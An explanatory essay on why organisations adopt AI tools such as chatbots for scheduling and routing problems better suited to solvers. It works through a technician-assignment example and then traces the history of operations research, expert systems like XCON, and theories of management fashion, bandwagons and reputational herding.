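# Why organisations adopt AI tools that do not fit their problems

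## What solvers, forecasting models and chatbots each do

Since the middle of the twentieth century, businesses and armed forces have used mathematical models to decide who works which shift, which van takes which route and how much stock to hold. This practice is called operations research. Its main tool is the solver, software that searches for the best solution to a problem stated as an objective and a set of constraints, and can often prove that no better one exists. Since 2022, many organisations have used large language models for the same sort of problem. These are AI models that learn from text and produce text or code in reply to instructions. Most people know them through chatbots, programs that answer users in conversation.

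The newer tool sometimes suits the job, but it is puzzling when a firm launches a chatbot for a rostering or routing problem although software for that exact problem is already on the market. In the blog post *Google OR-Tools*, a solution architect recounts that initial research showed the problem was not new. Good but expensive commercial products already existed, as did OR-Tools, Google's open-source optimisation software, which stood out from the beginning. Choosing generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) anyway seems to be common. In *Why GenAI isn’t a silver bullet*, Leinar Ramos, an analyst at the technology advisory firm Gartner, lists field workforce scheduling and route optimisation among the tasks for which organisations typically misuse it.

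Organisations have practical reasons to choose a chatbot over a solver. In *Democratizing Optimization with Generative AI*, Simchi-Levi, Dai and colleagues (2025) find that planners, even in data-driven firms, default to spreadsheets, rules of thumb or, increasingly, ChatGPT. Planners use formal optimisation only for occasional large projects, if at all. The researchers attribute this to the way firms deploy solvers. The data is often stale by the time the solver runs. Managers cannot see the reason for a surprising recommendation, and to add a business rule they may have to file an IT ticket and wait for a specialist. A chatbot accepts plain English and replies in seconds. Whether it is the wrong purchase depends on each tool's inputs and outputs, and on what can be guaranteed about the results.

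### Three technicians, three jobs

Suppose a repair firm must send each of three technicians to one of three jobs. These are the travel times in minutes:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| Ben | 11 | 25 | 28 |
| Cara | 20 | 22 | 24 |

A dispatcher in a hurry might pick the shortest trip on the sheet, cross out that technician and that job, and repeat. This sends Ana to job 1 (10 minutes), Cara to job 2 (22) and Ben to job 3 (28), for a total of 60 minutes. The best plan takes 47 minutes, with Ana at job 2 (12), Ben at job 1 (11) and Cara at job 3 (24). Ana's trip is two minutes longer, but it frees job 1 for Ben, who is far from the other jobs.

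The dispatcher's rule is a heuristic, a procedure that finds a good solution quickly without proving it is the best. It needs the same table of numbers as any other method. Its plan here is a feasible solution, meaning that it breaks none of the constraints, but it takes 13 minutes more than the best possible 47, an optimality gap of 28%. On another table, the rule might find the optimum, or it might fail to produce a feasible plan. For example, if Ben had been certified only for job 1, the rule would have given that job to Ana before reaching him, leaving him with no job he could do.

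To hand the problem to a solver, someone has to write it in symbols. Let cᵢⱼ be the travel time of technician i to job j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if technician i takes job j and 0 otherwise. The problem is then:

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to

- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for each technician i
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for each job j
- xᵢⱼ = 0 or 1 for every pair

The sum on the top line, total travel time, is the objective. The lines below it are hard constraints, which a plan may never break. Every technician gets exactly one job, every job gets exactly one technician, and no technician can be split between jobs.

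With three jobs there are only 6 possible assignments, which the dispatcher could list by hand. With twenty there are about 2.4 quintillion, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need some 77 years. An ordinary computer can still solve the twenty-job problem in a moment, without checking them all. *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem* (Kuhn, 1955) introduced the standard algorithm, which builds on earlier work by two Hungarian mathematicians. According to Bertsekas (1981), the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of jobs, so doubling the jobs takes roughly eight times the computation. The number of possible assignments grows far faster, and adding a twenty-first job multiplies it by 21.

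The idea behind the algorithm also gives a proof that no plan can take less than 47 minutes. Ana must travel at least 10 minutes wherever she goes, Ben at least 11 and Cara at least 20, which makes 41. Subtracting each person's minimum from their row of the table leaves 0, 2 and 20 for Ana, 0, 14 and 17 for Ben, and 0, 2 and 4 for Cara. Somebody has to do job 2 and somebody has to do job 3, and the smallest remainders in those columns are 2 and 4. So every plan takes at least 41 + 2 + 4 = 47 minutes, and the plan above takes exactly that. (Kuhn maximised total ratings instead of minimising total minutes, but the reasoning is the same with the signs reversed.) Anyone can check this proof by hand, without trusting the software that found the plan.

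### What a solver can and cannot promise

Real rosters must respect rest periods, part-time contracts and skills, and few match a problem with its own special algorithm, so general-purpose solvers handle them. *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a guide from Gurobi, which sells one of the leading solvers, explains the usual method, branch and bound. The solver first drops the requirement that certain variables be whole numbers, which leaves a much easier problem. If the answer sets one of those variables to 5.7, the solver splits the problem into two versions, one where the variable is at most 5 and one where it is at least 6, and repeats the process on each. It discards any branch that cannot beat the best feasible solution found so far.

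As it searches, a solver tracks the cost of the best plan found so far and a lower bound on the cost of any plan. Gurobi's manual page *MIP Logging* states that the optimal cost always lies between these values. When the two values are equal, the solver has proved that its plan is optimal. If a user stops early with a gap of 2%, a better plan could cut the cost by at most 2%, a guarantee that rules of thumb don't provide.

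One limit on the guarantee is time, and a model's size is a poor guide to how long the solver will need. In a talk for Gurobi, Achterberg (2022) described a model with 3.4 million yes-or-no variables that the solver finished in 70 seconds, and another with 56 variables that it had not finished after 10,000 seconds. By then the gap on the small model was down to 0.09%, which most businesses would accept.

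The other limit matters more in practice. The proof applies only to the model that someone typed in, which may not match the real problem. Suppose the person who wrote out the technician problem forgot the line that gives each job one technician. The solver would send Ana, Ben and Cara all to job 1, report a total of 41 minutes, and prove it optimal. Writing the constraints correctly takes training. *SmartAPS* (2025), a paper on planning software with co-authors at Huawei, notes that using solvers requires a high level of expertise in both the subject and the software. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OR-License*, cite a Gurobi survey in which 82% of respondents held a master's degree or a doctorate. A firm without such people may get no benefit from a solver licence.

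### Forecasts, text and agents

The travel times in the table can be estimated with a machine-learning model. The model uses records of past cases, such as thousands of earlier trips with their distances, hours and weather, to produce an estimate for a new case. Nobody can guarantee any single estimate, but an analyst can hold back some of the past trips and measure how far off the model is on those. The measured error is a reliable guide to future trips only if they resemble the past ones.

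A forecast of travel times does not decide who should go where, so the firm still needs a solver or a heuristic. Either one takes the forecasts as given, so errors in them carry over into the plan. If roadworks stretch Ben's trip to job 1 from 11 minutes to 30, the plan the solver chose as optimal takes 66 minutes. A different plan (Ana to job 1, Ben to job 2, Cara to job 3) would have taken 59. The solver would still have reported a gap of zero. If the firm instead trains a predictive model to produce the roster itself, it cannot assume the roster will follow the rules. QuantumBlack (2025), the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, acknowledges that traditional machine-learning algorithms often struggle with hard constraints, though it sells its own remedy.

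A large language model replies to text piece by piece, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of what came before, and is trained further to make its replies useful. It can read a rambling email about who cannot work with whom, which no solver can. Given the table above, a current model may well answer 47. But the answer comes without a bound, and the way the model generates text does not rule out a plan that sends two people to one job. *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), compares three ways to use these models. A model that answers directly offers no formal guarantee and little that an auditor could inspect. If the model instead translates the problem into symbols and passes it to a solver, the result has the solver's guarantee as long as the translation is right. The model can also write a new algorithm, which people can read and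 run again for free, but the algorithm is a heuristic and offers no proof for its answers.

Gartner's *When Not to Use Generative AI* rates generative AI as highly useful for writing content, conversation and finding knowledge, but hardly useful for forecasting or planning when it is the main technique. In *Why LLMs are not Always the Answer*, Mathey Garcia-Rada, lead data scientist at the copper producer ASARCO, describes running a team that does not use language models for most of its problems, because those problems require predictions from industrial data.

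AI agents blur these categories. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads files, writes and runs code, looks at the result and tries again. It takes in a goal and some access rights, and gives back actions or finished files. An agent can install OR-Tools, write out the constraints and run the solver without being asked to. The best agent that Wang and colleagues tried on 31 real commissions delivered feasible plans 88% of the time, at close to expert quality. Any guarantee then depends on which tools the agent used and who checked the model it wrote. Peran and colleagues call the main danger a silent formulation failure, where the code runs without an error message but describes the wrong problem, like the version that sent all three technicians to job 1.

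### Four tests of fit

A tool fits a problem when it does the job better, or at lower total cost, than the available alternatives. Judging fit therefore means comparing the tool with those alternatives. A very capable model can be a poor fit for a task that a free program already does. A crude rule can fit well when no better tool is worth its price.

If the output must obey hard constraints, the firm needs either a method that enforces them or a separate program that rejects any plan that breaks one. A roster that breaks the law on rest periods is useless, however short the travel times. Wang and colleagues give infeasible plans no credit when they score them. A draft job advertisement has no comparable rule to break, and an editor can fix a weak sentence.

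Broken rules are easy to detect, since a short program can check a whole roster in well under a second. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) recommends this kind of check, with the language model proposing a solution and a conventional algorithm verifying it. A missed saving is harder to see. The dispatcher with the 60-minute plan receives no complaints and has no reason to suspect that it wastes 13 minutes. Wrong answers in prose can be the hardest to detect, because a false statement about overtime pay reads as smoothly as a true one, and the employee asked because they didn't know the answer.

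The cost of running a tool includes the licence and the work of maintaining the model, checking its output and correcting mistakes. It also depends on how often the problem recurs. Peran and colleagues point out that a language model that solves problems directly needs many calls each time, while one that translates them for a solver needs between one and ten. One that writes a reusable algorithm is expensive once and then costs nothing further. The reusable options look attractive for a roster that a firm redraws every morning, but a chatbot may be sensible for a single office move, since a firm wouldn't hire a specialist to model such a small task.

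The existing method is the baseline for judging a new tool, but people easily skip this comparison. In the technician example, the dispatcher's rule gives 60 minutes and the optimum is 47, so no tool can save more than 13 minutes a day, or about 54 hours over 250 working days. If the new software costs more per year than 54 hours of technicians' time, the firm should keep its rule of thumb. If an experienced dispatcher already finds plans of 48 minutes, even perfect software could save only about four hours a year. Solvers and chatbots can both fail this test. Gartner's guide likewise suggests trying a simpler technique before generative AI, because it is often cheaper, less risky and easier to understand.

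### One firm, two tools

These questions apply to each of a firm's tasks separately. Microsoft's cloud business shows how two tasks that look like one can need different tools. Each week its planners decide which servers to ship, from which supplier, to which data centre and on what day. A solver produces the plan using a model described by Simchi-Levi and colleagues, which resembles the technician problem but is much larger. The solver minimises the combined cost of delays, unmet demand and shipping, subject to limits on stock, floor space and the number of servers each site can receive in a day.

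The planners know the business but are not necessarily specialists in optimisation, and they used to take their questions about the plan to the engineers. An answer took 2.5 days on average. In 2023 Microsoft put a language model between the planners and the solver. A planner can now type a question, such as what happens if a supplier is out of action for a month. The language model turns the question into a change in the data, setting that supplier's availability to zero, and the solver runs again. The language model then describes the new plan and the change in cost. Answers come almost immediately, the team spends 23% less time on the work, and accuracy is around 90% on the questions the system supports. These are before-and-after figures from an article co-written by a Microsoft researcher, so they deserve some caution. A wrong answer can still mislead a planner, but the solver enforces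 the limits in the optimisation model.

Udell's Stanford lecture slides, *OptiMUS*, list this "copilot" role separately from asking a language model for the solution itself. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (2025) describes a similar division of labour for staff rosters. The language model only picks the numbers out of a written request, and prewritten templates turn them into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), the type of model shown in symbols above. The language model may misread a number, but it cannot leave out a constraint that the template contains.

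The repair firm could work the same way. Ben writes in the morning to ask why he has job 1 and whether he can swap with Ana. A language model turns the request into a constraint, the solver finds that the swap would add 12 minutes to the team's driving, for a total of 59, and Ben is told the result. His next question, about how much leave he has left, can be answered with the right record and a clear sentence, without the solver. If the firm had bought only the chatbot, Ben would get his replies just as fast, but the roster would still take 60 minutes of driving.

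## Operations research and expert systems, 1950s to 1995

Solvers were once the new tool, and by the 1970s a founder of operations research was complaining that specialists bent problems to suit their techniques. The field had started from problems instead. As Britain prepared for war with Germany in the late 1930s, scientists insisted on studying military tactics as well as designing gadgets. According to Pidd (2001), in *The futures of OR*, their early successes spread the practice through the British war effort and then to the United States.

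After the war the scientists moved into industry. Britain's National Coal Board called its team the Field Investigation Group, which suggested fieldwork more than mathematics. Some of the later, more mathematical work was very profitable. In the 1960s American Airlines began to study how many seats on a flight to sell at a discount and how many to keep for travellers who book late and pay more. In 1992 the airline's own analysts estimated the benefit of the resulting models at $1.4 billion over three years. The problem suited the method because the airline had a clear objective, revenue, and faced the same decision on thousands of flights.

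### Ackoff's complaint and the replies

There were early signs that techniques might come to dominate the field. In 1956 Koopman coined two mock diagnoses, "linearitis" and "maximitis", which Reisman and Oral (2005), in *Soft Systems Methodology*, recall as early warnings. The names suggest a compulsion to treat every relationship as a straight line and to maximise something. A year later The Economist reported that, at the field's first international conference, the American experts were more concerned with elaborating techniques, while British speakers described practical cases.

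Russell Ackoff co-founded one of the first university departments of operations research, co-wrote one of the first textbooks and was president of the American professional society. But in *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979), he pronounced American operations research dead, though not yet buried, and mostly blamed the universities. By the mid-1960s, he wrote, most of the academics who taught the subject in America had never practised it. They trained students on imaginary cases, and people came to identify the field with mathematical models. It had once stood for the ability to work out what a manager's problem was, solve it and keep the solution working as conditions changed. *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (McGee's Musings, 2003) reproduces long passages of Ackoff's argument.

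Ackoff thought the field had therefore begun to choose situations to suit its techniques. Practitioners, he wrote, "sought, selected and distorted them so that favoured techniques could be applied". He preferred to call what managers really face a "mess", a set of connected problems involving people who want different things. An analyst who optimises one part of a mess in isolation may leave the rest no better. The repair firm in the earlier example can cut its driving from 60 minutes to 47, but if its customers are angry because technicians arrive without the right parts, shorter drives will not satisfy them.

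Pidd stresses that Ackoff accepted the value of mathematical scheduling for tactical work and doubted only that it could handle what he called messes. His critique is therefore compatible with using a solver for a roster, provided someone first checks that the roster is what needs fixing, and the same check applies before adopting a chatbot.

British practitioners had reason to think that the diagnosis did not fit them. Pidd notes that their graduate courses already included projects inside organisations. In 1983 Britain's Operational Research Society set up a commission to study what its members did at work. The practitioners it surveyed reported little explicit use of the traditional mathematical techniques, though they often used statistics and other quantitative methods. They also stressed the political skill needed to get anything done in an organisation. These answers suggest that the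 profession was not forcing linear programs on its employers. However, the commission accepted members' own definitions of operations research, so it was likely to find varied practice.

*The Practice of OR* (Sims, 1981) examined the obstacles facing practitioners who wanted to follow Ackoff's suggestions. Companies that are short of money may also cut useful teams, and *Paradigm Change in Operations Research* (Kirby, 2007) traces the field's crisis of confidence in Britain partly to the end of the post-war boom, when companies shrank or closed their operations research groups.

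Two decades later, Pidd judged Ackoff partly right. New methods for messy problems had developed, but large optimisation models had kept a strategic role, for instance in airline-style pricing. The field survived but, much as *Changing the Future of Operations Research* (1979) had warned, it lost its identity as other fields absorbed it. Pidd's graduates were in demand, but mostly under job titles such as business analyst or credit analyst, and the public hardly knew that their subject existed. A method used under other names has few people to recommend it, which may help to explain why a manager today can overlook a solver.

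### The law of the instrument

In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), the philosopher Abraham Kaplan had already called this general tendency the law of the instrument: a small boy with a hammer will find that everything he meets needs hammering. Kaplan was writing about scientists, who tend to formulate problems in ways that require the techniques they are good at.

The law concerns how people describe a problem before they compare tools. Suppose the repair firm's technicians keep arriving late. An optimisation specialist sees bad assignments and asks for the table of travel times. A machine-learning specialist sees bad forecasts of those times, and a chatbot vendor sees customers who don't know about the delay. Each may be describing a real problem. But once the firm accepts one description, the matching tool seems the obvious purchase, and even a fair comparison of products in that category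 will not show that the firm needed a different kind of tool.

Using a familiar tool can be reasonable. McGee's Musings, whose writer had worked as a stage carpenter, reports that a tool within reach was often much more useful than the perfect tool back in the shop. It also draws from carpentry the lesson that you can usually adapt one of your tools to the problem, but rarely the reverse. A familiar method needs no training or new contract, and those savings are part of the total cost that determines fit.

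### Decisions that solve nothing

Kaplan's law can explain a specialist's choice, but many purchases involve many people with different aims. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, proposed that such decisions depend heavily on timing. They described four fairly independent streams: problems, solutions, participants, and "choice opportunities", which are occasions when an organisation is expected to decide something, such as a budget round or an expiring contract. Each choice opportunity is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time.

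In this account, a solution exists before anyone needs it, because it is somebody's product. The researchers' example was the computer, which they called "an answer actively looking for a question". They thought starting with a solution was sometimes reasonable, because an organisation often cannot tell what its question is until it has seen an answer. A new tool may therefore reveal a neglected problem.

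Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into a computer simulation with ten choices, ten decision makers and twenty problems. One choice and two problems enter in each of the first ten periods, and a run lasts twenty periods. Decision makers have a limited supply of energy, which stands for time and attention. In every period the following happens:

1. Each active problem attaches itself to one choice, picking whichever of those open to it seems closest to a decision.
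2. Each decision maker likewise puts energy into the eligible choice that is closest to a decision.
3. The organisation makes a choice once the energy spent on it covers the needs of all the problems attached to it.

A choice can therefore end in three ways. In "resolution", people put in enough work to deal with the attached problems. In "oversight", they decide quickly, while the problems are attached to other choices. In "flight", the problems move to a more attractive choice, and people then make the original decision without dealing with them.

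Flight is the least obvious of these. Suppose the repair firm is deciding whether to sign a software contract, and the attached problems are missed appointments and high overtime. Under the simulation's moderate workload, each problem needs 2.2 units of energy, so the managers must put in 4.4 before they can sign. Then a decision about hiring comes closer to completion, and both problems move to that decision. The contract now needs no energy, so the firm signs it, but the missed appointments and overtime are as bad as before.

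The researchers varied the workload, the distribution of energy, and the rules on who could take part in each choice and which problems could be raised there. Combined with different orders of arrival, these variations gave 324 runs. On average, the simulated organisations made nine of their ten choices but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Only 40% of choices resolved any problem. Lack of energy does not fully explain this, because the organisations had in principle just enough energy to solve every problem under the heaviest load, and three times as much as they needed under the lightest.

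Structure strongly affected how often choices resolved problems. When each problem could go to only one choice, 58% of choices resolved problems, against 26% when any problem could go anywhere. But under that restriction, problems tended to wait longer before anyone took them up. Important choices resolved problems less often than unimportant ones. Among choices that arrived early in the runs with a hierarchy, organisations made 86% of the important ones by flight or oversight, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones.

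These exact shares deserve little weight, partly because the published program does not properly detect the three styles of decision. The broader result has held up better. In CoMSES Net's *The Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, a later reconstruction, members can also pass difficult problems to colleagues, but most decisions still solve nothing. In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi put human subjects in a similar setting. Most followed a strategy consistent with the original model, although their behaviour was more varied.

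A bigger gap, for technology purchases, is that the simulation contains no individual solutions. Cohen and colleagues represented all solutions by a single number, 0.6, by which they multiplied everyone's energy. The runs can therefore show that organisations may make many decisions and solve few problems, but they do not test the claim about computers in search of questions. That claim rests on the verbal theory and on studies of decision-making, mostly in universities, where goals are vague and people drift in and out of committees. The researchers thought their theory described some of the activity in almost any organisation, but never all of it. A firm with an "innovation budget" to spend by December may well fit the garbage can model, while one replacing a broken delivery van probably does not.

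### XCON, a tool that fitted

Expert systems were the next major tool to reach business, and the first form of AI that many firms bought. An expert system is a program built from rules that people write by hand, usually after interviewing a specialist. A factory's rule might be to send no more work to a machine when the work waiting there exceeds a certain level. The program compares its rules with the facts of a case, applies the rules that match, adds the results to the facts and repeats.

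The best-known example began with a real problem. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers to order, and its staff had to pick compatible parts from tens of thousands of alternatives. DEC first tried to write a conventional program to do this and failed, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. It then turned to John McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote the expert system known as R1 or XCON. XCON took the customer's requirements and assembled a full specification of the machine, one rule at a time.

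DEC put XCON into use in 1981. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, and it saved the company an estimated $25 million a year. XCON is a strong example of a tool that fit its problem, since the obvious alternative had already failed. O'Keefe and Preece report in *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that many engineering companies later adopted similar systems, which could cut the time to specify an order from days or weeks to hours.

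The $25 million in savings has to be set against the heavy upkeep XCON required. As DEC relied on XCON for more tasks, it had to revise and expand the rules, which led to extensive re-engineering. Middlesex University calls this rewriting expensive and attributes it to the weaknesses of simple rule-based programs. In such programs, a new rule may contradict an old one or stop it from ever applying, and nobody can see this by reading the new rule alone.

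XCON also had an outsized influence on other buyers. For several years it was the only expert system in commercial use by which companies could judge the technology, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. But its success in configuring computers was weak evidence that expert systems would work for other tasks, such as financial planning. O'Keefe and Preece write that XCON is famous partly because the VAX computers it configured for DEC were successful, and that nobody can name the expert systems that configured discontinued machines.

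### What became of the early systems

Some people in the industry expected disappointment. INPUT (1985), a market research firm, recalled Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century observation that people first overrate inventions like Charles Babbage's computing engine and then undervalue them. INPUT was certain that expert systems would go through the same cycle but not sure how far along they were. Market forecasts could be based on weak evidence. In early 1990, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* reviewed the past year and projected the next. Its editors admitted that their method was less than scientific, and much of their information came from vendors.

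Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used telephone calls to trace an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, and most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. Forecasters had expected the market to reach $4 billion, but it reached only about a tenth of that.

The reasons for disuse were mostly organisational. Gill found that many systems were short-lived because users had not accepted them or the firm could not keep the developers who understood them, rather than because they failed to meet technical or economic goals. Other systems failed in the move from development to routine maintenance, or were dropped when the organisation's priorities changed. O'Keefe and Preece likewise write that expert systems rarely fail for technical reasons.

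The tools may still have been partly at fault, not just the managers. A program that only one employee can repair is expensive to maintain, even if it runs perfectly, and a program that staff work around is not doing its job. O'Keefe and Preece describe systems that failed because they prescribed how professionals should reach a decision, and the professionals found ways to avoid them. However, an abandoned system was not necessarily a bad investment, since it may have earned back its cost before the task disappeared.

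Many expert systems also succeeded. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours or less. Firms have more reason to write about a system that works than one they have dropped, so this count cannot replace a follow-up like Gill's. The successful systems tended to do narrow jobs. A bank could let an expert system settle routine loan applications and pass the difficult ones to a person. Expert systems also did well at some production planning, where an exact mathematical model took too long to solve and an imperfect plan was still useful. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British businesses in the 1980s and found that the systems in operation were relatively simple.

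In other cases, people chose the tool before they had a problem for it. O'Keefe and Preece describe an earlier period when enthusiasts looked for applications they could build, whether or not these mattered to the business. Some organisations called a project an expert system only because the label exempted it from the usual development procedures. In four projects at General Electric, developers tended to add functions until the expert had no more ideas or the budget ran out, regardless of what users needed.

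In 1986 O'Keefe and two colleagues hoped that expert systems might become as fundamental to operations research as linear programming. Ten years later he called that hope naive. He and Preece now recommended expert systems for certain kinds of task, and said that developers who understood a problem well would probably write an algorithm or buy an off-the-shelf product instead.

By then sellers were dropping the term "expert system". When two makers of expert-system software merged to form Trinzic, they did not mention expert systems in their press release, and the makers of Crystal, a popular European product, repositioned it as a programming language. Interest recovered somewhat when the technology became associated with business process re-engineering, a popular programme for redesigning how companies work. O'Keefe and Preece thought it did not matter whether re-engineering was a fad, and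 found it useful that the phrase had got managers interested.

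## Models of why firms copy one another, 1983 to 1996

Companies that judged expert systems by DEC's XCON were relying on another firm's experience. Between 1983 and 1996, sociologists and economists proposed several explanations for why managers copy other organisations. In some, managers want approval or fear blame. In another, managers are trying to find out whether a tool works, but they can still all choose the wrong one.

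### Three pressures towards similarity

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983), asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. Their title refers to Max Weber, who feared that bureaucracy controlled people so efficiently that they could not escape it, as Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism* explains. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the main force behind this was no longer market competition but the state and the professions. They described three pressures:

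- Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on, such as a government, a parent company or a large customer.
- Mimetic pressure arises when managers are unsure what to aim for or how a technology works, and copy an organisation that seems to know.
- Normative pressure comes from the professions. Managers who took the same courses and belong to the same associations bring similar ideas of good practice to each employer.

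The repair firm from the earlier example could face all of these pressures. An insurer that supplies half the firm's work might insist on an AI booking system. If the owner doesn't know why technicians miss appointments, she might buy whatever a larger rival bought. A new operations director might install the system that everyone on his degree course admired.

A firm can gain legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept it as properly run, even from a tool that doesn't work. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes organisations as conforming to "rationalized myths", shared beliefs about the proper solution to a common problem. Legitimacy can still be worth money. A booking system may pay for itself without improving bookings if it keeps an insurer from taking its business elsewhere.

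Some evidence suggests that organisations' reasons for adopting an innovation change as it spreads. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* (Rosenkopf and Abrahamson, 1999) describes a 1974 study of companies that reorganised themselves into separate divisions, supposedly to manage a wider range of businesses. From the 1940s to the 1960s, the companies that reorganised were those with more varied businesses, but after that the link disappeared. Researchers have found the same two stages with other innovations, where early adopters had the problem that the innovation solved and later ones adopted for some other reason. Later adopters may have been seeking legitimacy, but the pattern alone cannot establish this.

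### Who sets the fashion

Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, complained that most research on innovation assumed that new techniques benefit the organisations that adopt them. This made it hard to ask when inefficient techniques spread, or when organisations reject efficient ones. A theory in which only useful tools become popular does not explain why a firm might buy a chatbot that cannot produce a legal roster, or turn down a solver that can.

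Abrahamson (1996) explained the spread of new management techniques partly by the organisations that make a living from them. In *Management Fashion*, he defined a management fashion as a fairly short-lived collective belief, spread by "fashion setters", that a technique is at the forefront of management progress. The fashion setters are consulting firms, management gurus, the business press and business schools. They compete to sense what managers are starting to want, present a technique that meets that demand as the latest advance, and reach managers first. A business school that falls behind looks out of date and may lose support.

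Managers take part because investors, employees and customers expect them to use efficient methods and to keep improving. Often nobody can tell which methods are efficient, so it is safest to use one that these groups already believe in. The expectation of improvement also rules out last decade's technique, even if it still works. This may put a solver at a disadvantage, since a manager who installs a method from the 1950s cannot easily present it as progress.

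Abrahamson thought that gullibility was only part of why managers look for new techniques. They also do so because technology or the economy has opened a real gap in their performance, and following fashion can help them learn. He also warned that a technique can rise and fall in popularity without being a fashion, for example because a regulator required it and then dropped the requirement, or because the problem it solved went away.

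Abrahamson's main example was the quality circle, a meeting where workers discuss how to improve quality. Nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting quality circles between 1980 and 1982, and one estimate put the share among the Fortune 500 at 90%. The number of articles on the subject grew rapidly until 1983 and had fallen back to its earlier level by 1986. Abrahamson also plotted the thickness of the quality circle association's printed proceedings, which rose and fell in much the same way. A later survey indicated that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 adopters had given up their circles by 1987.

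That survey matters because articles measure attention, not use. Aksom (2022), in *Reconciling conflicting predictions about transience and persistence of management concepts*, argues that journalists often stop writing about a technique while organisations continue to use it routinely. Most quality circles do seem to have closed, but a circle might have done its work before closing. Later researchers tested more directly whether following fashion benefits organisations.

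### A bandwagon of ten firms

A consultant may persuade the first few firms, but the number of adopters can then put pressure on the rest. Abrahamson and Rosenkopf (1993), in *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons*, built a mathematical model of this process. In a simplified version, a firm adopts a tool when

own assessment + w × number of earlier adopters > 0

A firm's own assessment is the profit or loss it expects from the tool itself. The weight w measures how much each earlier adoption influences the firm.

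Suppose ten firms value a tool at +1, −1, −2 and so on down to −9. Only the first expects a profit, and it adopts without any encouragement. If w is 1.2, the others follow like this:

| Adopters so far | Pressure on the rest | Firms that adopt next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | −2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | −3 |
| 4 | 4.8 | −4 |
| 5 | 6.0 | −5 |
| 6 | 7.2 | −6 and −7 |
| 8 | 9.6 | −8 and −9 |

All ten firms adopt the tool, though nine expected a loss. If their assessments were right, they lose 44 in total. If w is 0.9, the one enthusiast puts a pressure of only 0.9 on the firm at −1, which is too little to make it adopt, so the bandwagon never starts.

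The result can also depend on a single firm. If the firm that valued the tool at −1 had valued it at −1.3 instead, it would have resisted a pressure of 1.2, and one firm would have adopted the tool instead of ten. The average valuation would have barely changed, from −4.4 to −4.43. The number of adopters can therefore be a very poor guide to what firms think of a tool.

In the original model, w stands for ambiguity, or how unsure firms are about what the innovation will bring. The firms' assessments follow a bell curve instead of even steps. The original work also covers how many firms keep the innovation after the bandwagon. It distinguishes institutional pressure, the fear of looking abnormal when most others have adopted, from competitive pressure, the fear of falling well below the average if the innovation succeeds. A manager under competitive pressure may expect a small loss from a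 tool and still buy it as insurance against a large one.

In 1999 Rosenkopf and Abrahamson extended the model and ran it with twenty firms that, on average, expected a loss. When the firms nearly agreed with one another, no bandwagon started, because no firm was optimistic enough to adopt first. Slightly more disagreement produced large bandwagons, but much more made them smaller, because the gap between one firm's opinion and the next was often too large for the bandwagon to continue. Bandwagons spread furthest when the firms with the best reputations started them. They could occur even when firms learned how much money earlier adopters had lost.

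This last finding depends partly on the extended model's assumption that, as a situation becomes more ambiguous, firms give less weight to other firms' results and more to those firms' choices. That is plausible for a tool with diffuse benefits, such as a general-purpose assistant, but less so for route planning, where miles are easy to count. The simulations show that a loss-making tool can spread in this way, but nobody had measured w in real firms.

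### Failing in company

The bandwagon model treats a firm as a single decision maker, so it leaves out the career concerns of the manager who signs the contract. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may ignore what they know about an investment and imitate one another to protect their reputations. This is rational for the managers, but it wastes information that everyone could have used.

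In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment. Each is either smart or dumb, but nobody, including the managers, knows which. Smart managers receive useful evidence and dumb ones receive noise. The crucial assumption is that smart managers tend to see the same evidence, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Once the result is known, employers revise their opinion of each manager.

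A numerical example makes the incentive clearer. Suppose half of all managers are smart, the investment is as likely to be good as bad, and all smart managers see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time. Dumb managers might as well toss a coin. If employers assume that both managers acted on their own evidence, Bayes' rule gives these chances that the second manager is smart:

| Second manager's choice | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
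|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

A mistake she shares with the other manager barely hurts her reputation, because two smart managers could easily have made it, but a mistake she makes alone damages it badly. Being right alone also helps her less than being right together, because two smart managers would never have disagreed. She therefore does best to copy, regardless of her own evidence. Once employers expect her to copy, they learn nothing from her choice, and her reputation stays at 50%. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes this as preserving the fog around a manager's ability. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) summarises the motive as "share the blame".

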